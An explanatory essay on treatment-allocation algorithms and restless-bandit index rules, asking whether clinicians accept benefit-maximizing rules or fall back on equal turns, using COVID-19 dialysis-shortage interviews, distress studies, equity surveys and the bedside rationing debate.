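# Clinician acceptance of treatment-allocation algorithms and the cost of equal-turn rules

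## How allocation rules choose patients, and why clinicians might refuse them

A clinic that can treat only 20 of its 100 patients each day needs an allocation rule, a procedure for deciding who receives a treatment when there is not enough for everyone. The rule can be as simple as first come, first served, or it can be an algorithm that estimates how much each patient would gain from treatment and selects the 20 who would gain most. Researchers have proposed such algorithms for supporting tuberculosis patients in India and for deciding the order of hepatitis C treatment in American prisons.

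An allocation rule that does the most good in total can still leave some patients with nothing, day after day. The doctors and nurses who have to carry it out may find that unacceptable. If they set the algorithm aside and give every patient a turn, much of the benefit may be lost. Each of these steps is plausible, but evidence is needed to show how much of this happens in practice.

### Why the sickest patient may not come first

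Suppose the treatment is a phone call from a nurse that helps patients keep taking their medicine, and the nurse can make 20 calls. A benefit-maximizing rule seeks the largest total expected benefit, regardless of who receives it. For each patient, it subtracts the expected outcome without a call from the expected outcome with one, then ranks everyone by the difference. The nurse calls the top 20. A moderately ill patient whom the call would keep out of hospital therefore ranks above a very ill patient whom it would not help, even though most people's instinct is to call the sickest.

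Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie (2026), in *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population*, prove that this is the best rule if only the present period counts. They then correct the ranking for the effect of treatment on a patient's later health. They tested the correction by simulating 1,000 patients competing for 100 places in a program where nurses and social workers help vulnerable people follow their treatment plans, and counted the days patients spent at home rather than in hospital. Compared with the uncorrected ranking, the corrected one added 377 home days a year per 1,000 patients over about two and a half years, and 1,549 a year over about twelve and a half. This is a small improvement, at most about a day and a half per patient per year. The main limitation is that the model treats the effect of treatment on each patient as known. In practice someone has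 to estimate it, and nobody ever observes the same patient both treated and untreated over the same months.

Treatments can also differ in how much of the scarce resource they use up. Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, show that the right score is then expected benefit per unit of expected cost:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]}{E[C(1) - C(0) \mid X = x]}$$

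Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, $C(1)$ and $C(0)$ are the matching costs, and $x$ is what the hospital knows about the patient beforehand. Their example is an intensive-care unit. Type A patients gain 10 percentage points of survival from admission and stay 20 days, while type B patients gain 5 points and stay 5 days. With 100 beds, a unit that admits only type A takes in 5 patients a day and saves 0.5 lives a day, while a unit that admits only type B takes in 20 and saves 1. So the rule turns away the patients who would individually gain more, which a clinician at the bedside may find hard to accept.

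*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives arguments for and against ranking people by risk. Ranking by risk wastes resources when the people at highest risk are not the ones who would benefit most from help. But risk is much easier to estimate than benefit, and there can be strong moral reasons to rank by risk anyway, since it fits common ideas of who deserves help.

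A low place in a benefit ranking is therefore a poor guide to how ill a patient is. *Learning Who Benefits Most* (2026) recommends that hospitals record need, the recommended treatment and the actual allocation separately, because a patient they put off for lack of capacity may have great need and a lot to gain.

### Patients who change while they wait

The example so far covers one decision, but a real clinic decides every day whom to call, and patients get better or worse between decisions whether or not anyone calls them. The standard model for this is the restless bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and researchers call each patient an "arm". In the older, non-restless version of the problem, a machine stays the same until someone plays it. Each machine in that version has a simple score, and playing the machine with the highest score is optimal, as Niño-Mora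 recounts in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023). In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped the assumption that unplayed machines stay the same.

In its simplest medical form the model has these parts:

- Each patient is in one of two states, $s = 1$ (good, say taking the medicine) or $s = 0$ (bad).
- Each day the clinic takes one of two actions for each patient, $a = 1$ (treat) or $a = 0$ (wait).
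- The transition probability $P^{a}_{s,s'}$ is the chance that a patient in state $s$ today will be in state $s'$ tomorrow, given action $a$. Every patient has their own set.
- The clinic can treat $k$ of its $N$ patients per day. In the running example $k = 20$ and $N = 100$.

The aim is to maximize total patient-days in the good state. In *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) also assume that treatment makes every patient more likely to be in the good state tomorrow, whichever state they are in today. Their argument about clinicians is the starting point for what follows.

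Solving this exactly is hopeless for a clinic of any size, because 100 patients with two states each make $2^{100}$ combinations. Whittle's way round it was to relax the budget. Let the clinic treat $k$ patients a day on average, instead of exactly $k$ every day, and the problem falls apart into $N$ separate problems, one per patient, tied together only by a price. He expressed the price as a subsidy $m$ that the planner collects for every patient left untreated that day. With a tiny subsidy it is best to treat, and with a huge one it is best to wait. The Whittle index is the subsidy at which the planner is indifferent between the two:

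$$W(b) = \inf\{\, m : V_m(b, \text{wait}) \ge V_m(b, \text{treat}) \,\}$$

The letter $b$ stands for the probability that the patient is in the good state, since a clinic often learns a patient's true state only when it makes contact. $V_m$ is the total reward the planner can expect from that patient, now and later:

$$V_m(b, \text{wait}) = m + r(b) + \beta\, V_m(b')$$

$$V_m(b, \text{treat}) = r(b) + \beta\,[\,b\, V_m(P^1_{1,1}) + (1-b)\, V_m(P^1_{0,1})\,]$$

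Here $r(b)$ is today's reward, $\beta$ discounts future rewards, $b' = b P^0_{1,1} + (1-b) P^0_{0,1}$ is the probability that a patient left untreated today will be in the good state tomorrow, and $V_m(b)$ is the larger of the two values. Each day the clinic computes the index for all 100 patients and treats the 20 with the highest.

The index makes sense only if raising the subsidy never switches the preferred choice from waiting back to treating. This property is called indexability, and researchers have to prove it for each model. Even when it holds, the index rule is a heuristic. According to Niño-Mora's review, the rule generally falls somewhat short of the optimum, though under suitable conditions the gap closes as the numbers of patients and treatments grow together. The review doesn't support the stronger claim by Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness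 Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, that the rule is optimal wherever indexability holds. Researchers still usually use it as a stand-in for the benefit-maximizing rule. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) extends the method to patients with three possible states, an extension motivated partly by medicines for diabetes, tuberculosis and other diseases.

### How a few patients can end up with everything

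The formula does not include how often a patient has already had a turn. For example, suppose a clinic can call one of two patients each day and can see whether each is well.

A call helps both patients, whether they are well or unwell. It raises patient A's chance of recovering by tomorrow from 10% to 90%, and A's chance of staying well from 20% to 95%. It raises patient B's chance of recovering from 10% to 30%, and B's chance of staying well from 60% to 70%.

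With no discounting, the index in this small case is the rise in the chance of being well tomorrow, multiplied by the extra well days (now and later) from being well rather than unwell. For A it is 0.75 × 1.05 = 0.79 when well and 0.80 × 1.11 = 0.89 when unwell. For B it is 0.10 × 1.67 = 0.17 when well and 0.20 × 2.00 = 0.40 when unwell. B's highest index is about half of A's lowest, so A gets the call every day.

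| Well days per 100 | No calls | Index rule | Alternating turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 11 | 95 | 55 |
| Patient B | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Both together | 31 | 115 | 92 |

Alternating would nearly double B's well days, but A would lose 40. It would keep 61 of the 84 well days gained over making no calls, or about 73%.

When the clinic cannot see a patient's state, B's score climbs with each day without a call, but it levels off and may never overtake A's. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026) model this in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*. Let $p$ be the chance that a patient who is taking the medicine lapses, $q$ the chance that a lapsed patient recovers unaided, and $x$ the probability that the patient has lapsed. Each day without contact moves $x$ to $p + (1 - p - q)x$, so $x$ rises from $p$ just after contact and levels off at $p/(p+q)$. If both chances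 are 10%, the probability of a lapse rises from 10% to 50%. The patient's score rises with $x$ and levels off too. If it levels off below another patient's lowest score, the patient will wait indefinitely.

Herlihy and colleagues checked how often that happens by generating 1,000 random pairs of patients and giving each pair one treatment a day for 365 days. In 515 pairs, the two patients' scores never overlapped, so one patient would receive all the treatments and the other none, however their health turned out. In most of the remaining pairs, the two patients received about the same number of treatments. In this model, then, whether one patient receives most of the treatments depends on how different the two patients are.

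The pattern persists with more patients. Li and Varakantham simulated 100 patients with 10 treatments per period over 1,000 periods. Equal sharing would have given everyone 100 treatments. Under the index rule, almost half the patients received none, while 30% received more than 50 each. They also describe a vicious circle in which a patient whom nobody calls slides into a bad state and, if treatment does little for people in that state, the patient's score falls further. This circle makes neglect worse, but patients can be neglected without it. In the invented pair, a call helps both patients more when they are unwell, and B still gets no calls.

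All these figures come from artificial patients. They show that a benefit-maximizing rule can exclude people who would have benefited, but not how often this would happen in a real clinic.

### Turns, lotteries and guarantees

The simplest alternative is round-robin, which treats patients in a fixed order so that everyone gets a turn before anyone gets a second. In the clinic with 20 places for 100 patients, each patient gets a call every fifth day. Random choice draws 20 names from all 100 each day. Patients get the same number of calls on average, but about a third will get none in any given five days, and about one in a hundred will get none in twenty. Neither rule uses any information about who would benefit.

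A minimum guarantee is a compromise between these and the benefit-maximizing rule. It gives every patient at least a certain amount of treatment and allocates the remaining capacity by ranked benefit. Li and Varakantham define the minimum as a count, requiring at least $\eta$ treatments in any stretch of $L$ periods. With the values they used (2 in 50), the guarantee takes up about two-fifths of the treatments. Herlihy and colleagues define it as a probability, giving every patient at least a chance $\ell$ of treatment each day, where $\ell$ is above zero and no higher than $k/N$. In the example clinic, setting $\ell$ to 5% uses 5 of the 20 daily places, while setting it to 20% uses all of them and turns the rule into a lottery with equal chances.

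All of these rules equalize access to treatment, fully or in part, rather than outcomes. For patients A and B to be well equally often, B would need roughly two calls in three. Both would then be well about 41 days in 100, and the pair would keep only about 61% of the benefit. He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, measure inequality in access and in outcomes separately and use a vaccine to illustrate the conflict. Choosing recipients at random gives everyone the same chance but leaves any difference in death rates between groups in place. Favoring the groups with more deaths can narrow that difference but makes access unequal. Herlihy and colleagues chose to equalize access because a clinic directly controls whom it treats and only indirectly controls how patients fare.

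Another rule gives priority to the worst off. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) illustrates it with ventilators, where one type of patient is more vulnerable and the other gains more from treatment. The paper's efficient rule serves those who gain more first and gives the vulnerable whatever is left, while its fair rule reverses the order. In its model, a planner becomes more likely to choose efficiency as ventilators get scarcer. Herlihy and colleagues use "worst off" unusually, to mean patients who would otherwise receive no treatment, which comes close to making priority a question of access again. A doctor who says that the sickest should come first means something different, and neither round-robin nor a minimum guarantee would satisfy her.

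### The argument about clinicians

Herlihy and colleagues did not develop their guarantee only because they thought it fairer. They also argued that it would work better in practice, since a rule does no good unless the people who have to apply it are willing to. The argument takes up a few sentences of their paper and comes down to three claims:

1. Clinicians reject allocation rules that shut some patients out.
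2. They then fall back on an equal rule such as round-robin, at a large cost in health.
3. Building fairness into the rule raises acceptance and loses less.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. For its claim that clinicians would reject an allocation rule, the ProbFair paper cites research on American clinicians' distress during the COVID-19 pandemic. For its claim about what they would fall back on, it cites work on people who depart from algorithms that make mistakes. This work is a weaker fit, because a clinician who thinks a ranking is accurate but unjust has a different complaint and may react differently. The paper uses simulations to measure how much round-robin loses and how much less its own algorithm, ProbFair, loses. No clinicians took part, so the paper argues that acceptance would improve but does not test this.

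The claims also need each other. If clinicians don't mind shutting patients out, the guarantee gives up benefit for no practical return (though it may still be the right thing to do). If they do mind but fall back on their own judgment, or on treating the sickest, then the loss from round-robin is the wrong number to worry about. And even if they do turn to round-robin, it matters how often. Say that clinicians abandon the benefit-maximizing rule a fraction $f$ of the time, that round-robin keeps a share $s$ of the benefit, and that a guaranteed rule which nobody abandons keeps a share $g$. The guaranteed rule comes out ahead only if

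$$f > \frac{1 - g}{1 - s}$$

If $s$ is 73%, as in the invented pair, and $g$ is a made-up 90%, the guarantee would produce more health than the ranking only if clinicians abandoned the ranking more than 37% of the time. This threshold would be higher if some clinicians abandoned the guaranteed rule as well.

Acceptance, adoption and adherence are different things. Acceptance is practitioners' judgment that a rule fits their professional and ethical standards, which is close to how Herlihy and colleagues define "acceptable". Adoption means that the organization uses the rule. Adherence means that individual decisions follow it, and a decision that departs from it is an override. (In the bandit papers, "adherence" usually refers to patients taking their medicine.) A hospital can adopt a rule that its doctors dislike. A doctor who accepts a rule can override it for a patient whose relevant circumstances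 are missing from the data, and another can follow a rule she thinks is wrong because the software doesn't let her override it. The health loss in the second claim comes only from decisions that depart from the ranking. Evidence that clinicians feel distress bears on acceptance, but establishing the health loss also requires evidence of what they then did.

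## Dialysis shortages in 2020: how clinicians avoided turning patients away

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 damaged the kidneys of so many critically ill patients that some American hospitals ran short of dialysis machines, fluids and trained nurses, and could not treat everyone in the usual way. Dialysis removes waste, excess fluid and potassium from the blood when the kidneys cannot. Without it, potassium can build up until it stops the heart. Clinicians had to decide how much dialysis each patient would get, so their accounts are evidence of what they did as well as how they felt.

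Butler, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care*, interviewed 61 clinicians between April 9 and May 26, 2020. They began with intensive-care doctors, kidney specialists and triage team members at their own institution, the University of Washington, then asked participants to suggest colleagues elsewhere. Of the 97 people they approached, 75 agreed to take part, and the researchers chose 61 of them to cover a range of roles and places. The participants worked in 15 states, but about six in ten were on the Pacific coast. Three-quarters were senior physicians. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and used open questions. Two researchers read the transcripts independently and grouped what they found into themes. After 30 transcripts they found no new ideas, and one of them coded the rest.

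Interviews like these can show that something happened and what reasons people gave for it, but not how often it happened. All four researchers were kidney specialists, which may partly explain why dialysis comes up so much. The researchers did not record how many COVID-19 patients each hospital had. Participants may also have held back, since one paused to wonder aloud how much they could reveal about their triage team's meetings.

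### The official plan and why nobody used it

Hospitals did have a plan for shortages. They drew on a framework from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, which distinguishes three levels of strain:

- **Conventional capacity** is ordinary care. *Surge Capacity and Capability* compares its upper end to "a busy day".
- **Contingency capacity** means that the hospital stretches and substitutes its resources, but patients still get care that works as well as usual.
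- **Crisis capacity** means that this is no longer possible. The hospital then adopts crisis standards of care, under which the goal changes from doing the best for each patient to doing the most good for the whole population.

At the crisis level, a special triage team decides who gets scarce treatment, instead of the clinicians at the bedside. The rule it follows aims to maximize benefit, but usually does so only roughly. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (2022) reports that most protocols for intensive care give priority to the patients most likely to survive. These are not always the patients who would gain most from treatment.

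The framework separated triage from bedside care to make decisions fairer and to spare clinicians from rationing. Triage teams would also see very little information about each patient, so that they could not favor anyone. Some of the planners Butler and colleagues interviewed doubted that this would work. One critical-care doctor thought it was hard to judge how sick patients were without reading their records and seeing them in person.

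None of the 61 clinicians reported that their hospital had moved to crisis capacity, even where dialysis was running out. One reason was that the plans focused on ventilators and intensive-care beds. A clinician in the South complained that nobody acknowledged dialysis as one of the scarcest resources, and asked whether any plan existed for rationing it if the rest of the system had not declared an emergency. *Dialysis resource allocation in critical care* confirms that how much dialysis was needed became clear only later in the pandemic.

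Planners also saw crisis standards as a last resort. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* describes how triage teams in San Diego County would take over only once a health system had exhausted its ability to expand. It can be hard to tell when that has happened if the shortage is of nurses rather than beds, because a hospital can ask a nurse to stay for another twelve hours. The dialysis shortages therefore fell under contingency capacity, where care was assumed to be about as good as usual and the framework gave clinicians no rule for choosing between patients.

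### Giving everyone something

Clinicians mainly tried to avoid refusing anyone outright. Some kidney specialists shortened dialysis sessions, and some delayed treatment until a patient's condition forced them to start. One specialist in the Northeast described two-hour sessions for people with very high levels of waste in their blood, and summed up the result as "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care."

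Several hospitals also turned to peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the patient's abdomen as the filter and needs no blood-filtering machine. One specialist who had ruled it out for very sick patients was using it three days later. Surgeons had to work quickly, and some catheters leaked. But *Peritoneal Dialysis as a Renal Replacement Therapy Modality* describes a series of 11 New York patients on ventilators, all of whom started it successfully within 24 hours of a bedside operation to place the catheter. Elsewhere, a doctor's son 3D-printed connectors for making dialysis fluid, and a physician appealed for supplies on Twitter.

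This behavior resembles an equal rule because it was meant to ensure that every patient got some treatment. The closest match to round-robin was a proposal, reported in *Continuous renal replacement therapy versus intermittent hemodialysis*, to run continuous dialysis for only 12 hours a day instead of the usual 24 so that two patients could share a machine. According to the same paper, one machine can usually serve three patients a day with ordinary intermittent sessions.

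But these clinicians considered how ill patients were, which round-robin ignores. One described sorting the whole list at the start of the week into patients who had to have dialysis on particular days, those who would probably benefit from a session, and those who could wait if given drugs. This is closer to guaranteeing each patient a minimum and giving the remaining capacity to the most urgent cases, although nobody had written down how large the minimum was.

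Some clinicians did choose who would get treatment. At one hospital on the Pacific coast, there was dialysis for one patient out of three, and the chief medical officer joined the doctors on their rounds and decided who would receive it. In the South, an intensive-care team with five or six candidates chose a 35-year-old with no other illnesses. A doctor in the Northeast described three or four diabetic patients in their sixties with the same potassium level and the same trouble breathing. There was no clinical reason to prefer one over another, so the choice became arbitrary.

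Clinicians could share dialysis among patients partly because it is given in doses. Ventilators and some kinds of nursing cannot be divided this way, or not safely. One clinician's team refused to have a nurse cover more than one ventilated patient when each patient needed their own nurse. The dialysis shortage may therefore have been unusually favorable to equal treatment, and clinicians may behave differently when they cannot divide a treatment.

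### What sharing cost is unknown

Butler and colleagues collected no data on patient outcomes, so their study cannot show whether this approach worsened patients' health, or by how much. That depends on how the benefit of dialysis grows with the dose.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a dialysis machine is free for eight hours and two similar patients need it. If four hours cut a patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points and eight hours cut it by 25, splitting the time equally gives a total reduction of 40 points, compared with 25 if one patient gets all of it, so the equal rule also maximizes benefit. But if four hours achieve nothing and eight hours cut the risk by 25 points, splitting the time helps neither patient. Clinicians worried about the second possibility. One said that everyone who needed dialysis received it, but that the dose was too small to contribute much to their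 care.

*COVID-19 and the Kidney* notes that two large trials found no significant effect on deaths or kidney recovery from starting dialysis early instead of at the standard time. This is only mildly reassuring about delayed starts, because neither trial enrolled COVID-19 patients and the clinicians interviewed sometimes waited beyond the standard time. One remembered potassium levels of 7, which is dangerously high, among patients who were eventually treated.

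### Why clinicians resisted an explicit rule

Clinicians in the interviews had several reasons for preferring to stretch dialysis rather than rank patients. The most obvious was their sense of duty to the patients in front of them. One California doctor said in a later round of interviews, "I can only advocate for the patients I'm taking care of." Doctors feel less duty to patients they have never met, even if those patients would benefit more from dialysis.

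Many clinicians also regarded rationing as taboo. One said that judging a particular man clearly unlikely to survive was practicing medicine, but using a committee's criteria to refuse dialysis to people over 80 or to long-term dialysis patients, many of whom are Black, was rationing. The two decisions could have the same result for the same patient. The objection is to following a general rule, so it applies to any algorithm. Fear of seeming to ration also made clinicians at one hospital less willing to discuss stopping treatment that was not working, which may have kept scarce equipment in use for little benefit.

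Official guidance did not always relieve clinicians of responsibility. One clinician whose hospital restricted COVID-19 tests still expected to feel responsible for any harm. Unlike the people who wrote the policy, this clinician could not point to the guidelines.

Finally, many clinicians had never seen the rules, so they could not accept or reject them. A planner in the Midwest or Mountain West said that the hospital had never shared its triage protocol with the medical staff as a whole. In the South, administrators told a clinician that a plan existed but would not provide it. The clinician wrote one, sent it to them and never really got a response.

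The interviews provide only limited evidence for Herlihy and colleagues' argument. The clinicians tried hard to avoid shutting patients out, which fits the claim that they would dislike a rule that did so. But no hospital asked them to apply such a rule, and none of them overrode an algorithm.

### Distress, and whether rules would relieve it

Clinicians experience moral distress when they feel prevented from giving the care they believe is right, whether by an external obstacle, such as a shortage, or an internal one, such as fear of the consequences. Palmer, Mccullough and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing clinician moral distress*, surveyed clinicians at 20 hospitals for American veterans about the worst period of the pandemic. Of those who answered, 81% reported at least some moral distress, and 23% called it intense or severe. Only 9.5% of the 3,396 clinicians contacted responded, and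 those who had suffered may have been more likely to reply. Shortages were only one of five causes that respondents described, and the others included bans on family visits and the risk of catching the disease.

One of the most distressed participants in the dialysis interviews, a doctor, had cried while walking home from work. The doctor dreaded having to choose between patients who needed dialysis equally, and wondered about having become an "angel of death". This doctor found it unbearable to have to choose arbitrarily, and an agreed rule might have helped with that. Some clinicians told Butler and colleagues that explicit guidelines would limit their distress, and others were grateful that their hospital had a structure.

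Senior doctors in Switzerland were divided too. Merlo, Lepori and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, interviewed nine of the eleven senior physicians at two hospitals in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton. Almost all welcomed the national triage guidelines. Three felt the guidelines gave them direction and protection, and one of the three said they made him feel that the limit he set was not just his own decision. Four others thought the guidelines should only be a general framework and that the treating doctor should make the final decision. One changed a criterion immediately because it did not suit his hospital. The hospitals also made doctors consult a colleague at the other hospital before refusing anyone intensive care, so that no one had to decide alone. Beds never ran out at these hospitals, so the doctors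 did not have to apply the hardest provisions of the guidelines they accepted.

The only study here that compares clinicians with and without resource-allocation guidelines found no sign that guidelines helped. Chou, Abramson and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Related to Self-Reported Distress Experienced by Physicians*, asked 164 New York physicians to rate from 1 to 10 their distress during their first COVID-19 triage decision. Average scores for physicians with and without guidelines differed by only 0.2 points. About 20% of those with guidelines had been severely distressed, against 22% of those without. Distress varied far more with whether the decision was consistent with the physician's core values. Among the 28 physicians who said it was not, 57% had been severely distressed, compared with 13% of the rest.

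This is weak evidence against guidelines, because some physicians may have received theirs only after their first decision, and only about 10% of the clinicians who received the wider survey responded. It does suggest that a rule's content matters more than its existence, since a physician who thinks a rule is wrong may not be comforted by having it in writing. But 83% of the physicians said their triage decision had been consistent with their values. That figure should have been much lower if doctors had thought most triage decisions were unethical, although the survey did not cover whether anyone had gone without treatment.

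Handing the decision to a triage team does not remove the distress either, because its members still have to decide. In *Perspectives of Triage Team Members*, a study of 41 people who took part in simulations in Washington State, participants found that the task could conflict with their professional values and required a different mindset from ordinary care. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, a Dutch simulation study, concludes that triage may distress team members and recommends psychological support for them.

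### When a crisis was declared

No hospital in the first study had officially entered a crisis, so the plan might still have worked if someone had activated it. Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, studied states where activation was more likely because there were official crisis declarations or press reports of crisis conditions. They interviewed 23 clinicians, 21 of them physicians, in California, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas between December 2020 and December 2021. The sample is small, and participants again recruited one another, so they may share similar views.

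The declarations changed little about how clinicians treated patients. In Idaho, which activated crisis standards of care in September 2021, one doctor said that the hospital's triage committee never met to rank patients, and that beds went to whoever came first or happened to phone just as one became free. Another said that every patient who wanted resuscitation got at least one attempt, whatever their prognosis, even though adrenaline was scarce. The clinicians had also expected legal protection but saw no evidence of it, and one did not want to find out in court how much protection the crisis standards gave.

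Many clinicians used their own judgment about who would benefit. A doctor in California became less willing to try a day or two of continuous dialysis on a patient who would probably die, because it would delay someone else's treatment. In Minnesota, when one place opened at a long-term care hospital, a doctor gave it without much thought to a patient of about 50 instead of one of 80, who seemed less likely to recover. These decisions are closer to maximizing benefit than to taking turns, although the doctors could compare only the patients they knew about.

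Clinicians did not necessarily think of this as rationing. One in Minnesota, who had discussed running dialysis machines for 12 hours on and 12 hours off, first called the idea rationing, then decided it was not, because it would provide care to more people.

There were also good reasons to doubt that a ranking could have handled the problem. An intensive-care doctor in Idaho had to choose between patients already in the hospital and patients waiting in small hospitals hours away. A less ill patient four hours away could be in more danger than a sicker one already in the hospital, and no available scoring system accounted for this. So a doctor who overrode such a score might still have been trying to maximize benefit.

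This evidence and the dialysis interviews count against the claim that clinicians fall back on round-robin. Clinicians divided treatment among patients where they could, and otherwise went by urgency, prognosis, age or order of arrival. First come, first served is not an equal-turn rule, since a patient whose hospital phones too late may never get a bed.

### What surveys say about equality and benefit

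Surveys can reach more people than interviews and give them all the same choice. The most direct survey uses a scenario that the physician Peter Ubel and colleagues published in 1996, in which a government can afford one of two screening tests for colon cancer. The cheap test can be given to everyone and would prevent 1,000 deaths, while the better test can be given to only half the people but would prevent 1,100. The equal option, giving everyone the cheap test, therefore keeps about 91% of the benefit.

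Li, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, put this choice to medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and practicing physicians at three Boston-area institutions. They received 881 responses, a rate of 44%. Singh, Corlin and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes on Equal Health Care Access versus Efficient Clinical Decisions*, surveyed staff across a hospital system in the same region about a similar choice. They received 1,346 responses, but from only about 9% of those invited.

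| Who answered | Chose the equal test |
|---|---|
| Prospective jurors (1996) | 56% |
| Medical ethicists (1996) | 53% |
| Medical students (Li and colleagues) | 36% |
| Residents (Li and colleagues) | 44% |
| Practicing physicians (Li and colleagues) | 53% |
| Hospital staff of all kinds (Singh and colleagues) | 48% |

About half of the practicing physicians would accept 100 more deaths to avoid leaving half the population out. This supports the idea that many clinicians care about equal access, but nearly half would choose the unequal test. In a Swiss survey that Li and colleagues cite, only 26% of physicians chose the unequal test, so the split may vary a great deal between countries. The equal test also gave up fairly little benefit. Nobody asked these physicians whether they would still choose it if it kept only 73% of the benefit, as alternating turns did in the earlier example of two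 invented patients.

Students were the least likely to choose the equal test. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite, on the theory that medical training wears down idealism. They suggest that caring for patients may make doctors more egalitarian, but they surveyed everyone at one time, so the difference could also be generational. Women chose the equal test more often than men in all three groups.

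Singh and colleagues also found that people in clinical roles were more likely than others to choose equal access, while administrators were more likely to choose efficiency. Administrators often choose the allocation rules that clinicians have to apply, so this difference makes clinicians less likely to accept the rules that are adopted.

Another survey seems at first to show the opposite. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people in Switzerland to rate the fairness of different principles for allocating donor kidneys, hospital beds in a flu epidemic and hip replacements. The respondents included general practitioners, medical students, other health professionals and lay people. In each scenario, only one person in five could receive the treatment.

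For donor kidneys, 80% of general practitioners thought it fair to prioritize the people likely to survive longest because of the transplant, which is close to a benefit-maximizing rule. 75% thought it fair to treat the sickest first. Lay people preferred the sickest first (84%) and the waiting list (70%), while general practitioners were divided about the waiting list. Both groups rated a lottery as very unfair, although it gives everyone an equal chance. Some American hospitals later used lotteries to allocate scarce COVID-19 drugs. The participants were volunteers, and the survey did not include round-robin as an option.

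The two sets of results are compatible if clinicians treat cases where everyone can be included differently from cases where some people must go without. In the screening scenario, one option includes everybody, and about half of the physicians choose it even though it saves fewer lives. In the Swiss scenarios, four in five people will go without whatever happens, and doctors want the choice made on medical grounds rather than by chance. The dialysis clinicians similarly shared treatment when they could and chose by urgency and prognosis when they could not. This is an interpretation, because no one has put both kinds of question to the same clinicians. If it is right, clinicians should resist a benefit-maximizing rule most when the treatment could easily be shared among everyone, as with phone calls, and least when it cannot, as with organs.

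The screening scenario also does not specify how the half offered screening would be chosen. Some respondents objected for this reason, not because an algorithm would exclude people who would benefit less. All of these surveys measure what people say about imaginary patients, so they provide evidence about acceptance but not adherence.

### Should doctors ration at the bedside?

The clinicians' unease reflects an old dispute in medical ethics about whether a doctor may ever give a patient less than the best care to save resources for others.

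The traditional view is that a doctor may not limit her own patient's care to save resources for others. Patients depend on doctors' knowledge and cannot easily check their advice, so they need the doctor to be on their side. If they suspect that she is also guarding a budget, they may stop trusting her and withhold information she needs. *Should physicians be gatekeepers of medical resources?* (2001) accepts that medicine has limits but calls it ethically untenable to make a doctor weigh the patient in her office against anonymous patients elsewhere. It argues that society should set the limits collectively, through fixed budgets or guidelines that accept cost-effective care. *Who Should Manage Care?* (1997) adds the practical objection that doctors at the bedside lack the information to allocate resources well, and that loyalty will lead them to pursue tiny benefits for their own patients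 when the resources could do much more good elsewhere.

In *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, Ubel (2002) defends the opposite view. He says a doctor rations at the bedside when the patient gets less than the best available care, the reason is to save society's resources, and the decision is up to the doctor. By this definition, a kidney specialist who shortened one patient's session to free the machine for another was rationing. Ubel thinks doctors do this all the time without admitting it. He and a colleague described to 1,000 American internists a doctor who offered a cheaper and less effective screening test to save society money. Only 20% of the internists thought this inappropriate. Asked whether it was rationing, 40% said yes, 40% said no, and 20% did not know.

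Ubel's main argument is that rules alone cannot ration care. Suppose a health plan wants doctors to try a cheap drug for acid reflux before an expensive one. It needs exceptions for patients who have already tried the cheap drug, cannot take it, have severe symptoms or need the expensive drug for a different illness, and it needs a way to check each exception. Doing this for all of medicine would be unmanageable. He prefers guidelines that doctors can depart from, and thinks doctors should sometimes be willing to give less than the best care. *A Defense of Physicians' Gatekeeping Role* argues that the law should change to match, so that doctors owe a duty to society as well as to the patient.

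Both sides accept that someone has to ration, but they disagree about whether doctors should take part. Doctors are not uniformly opposed. In *Physicians' views on resource availability and equity*, physicians in four European countries generally accepted limits on costs, and the policies they most often approved were those that operate close to the bedside. *Am I my brother's gatekeeper?* (2007) defends doctors who stay out of setting priorities, because they may feel that professional ethics requires it, but concludes that treating patients and setting priorities can be compatible under certain conditions.

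Some of the objections are weaker in a shortage than in a dispute about money. Patients may suspect that savings will go to an insurance company, but a dialysis machine that one patient gives up goes to another patient in the same hospital. The objection about information is stronger, because a busy doctor may not know who else is waiting. A hospital-wide allocation algorithm could supply that information, and could also take the decision away from the doctor, as supporters of the traditional view would prefer.

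But doctors who feel loyal to their patients may not leave the decision there. Ubel describes how, when Oregon tried to limit which treatments its public insurance for poor people would cover, doctors got around the limits by finding extra diagnoses that qualified their patients for coverage. At a hospital where he worked, stomach specialists had to approve every prescription for an expensive reflux drug, and they grew so tired of the phone calls that they told other doctors to write down that approval had been given. The Oregon doctors were bending the rules to get more for their own patients, and a doctor who overrides an algorithm for that reason has no particular motive to give everyone else a turn.

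## A simulated breathing-therapy program: the cost of equal turns and of a minimum guarantee

The dialysis interviews show how clinicians shared a scarce treatment, but nobody measured how much health patients lost as a result. Researchers can measure this easily in a simulation by applying different allocation rules to the same artificial patients and counting how many are well each day. Herlihy and colleagues did this for round-robin, random choice, the Whittle index rule and their own ProbFair, which guarantees every patient a minimum chance of treatment.

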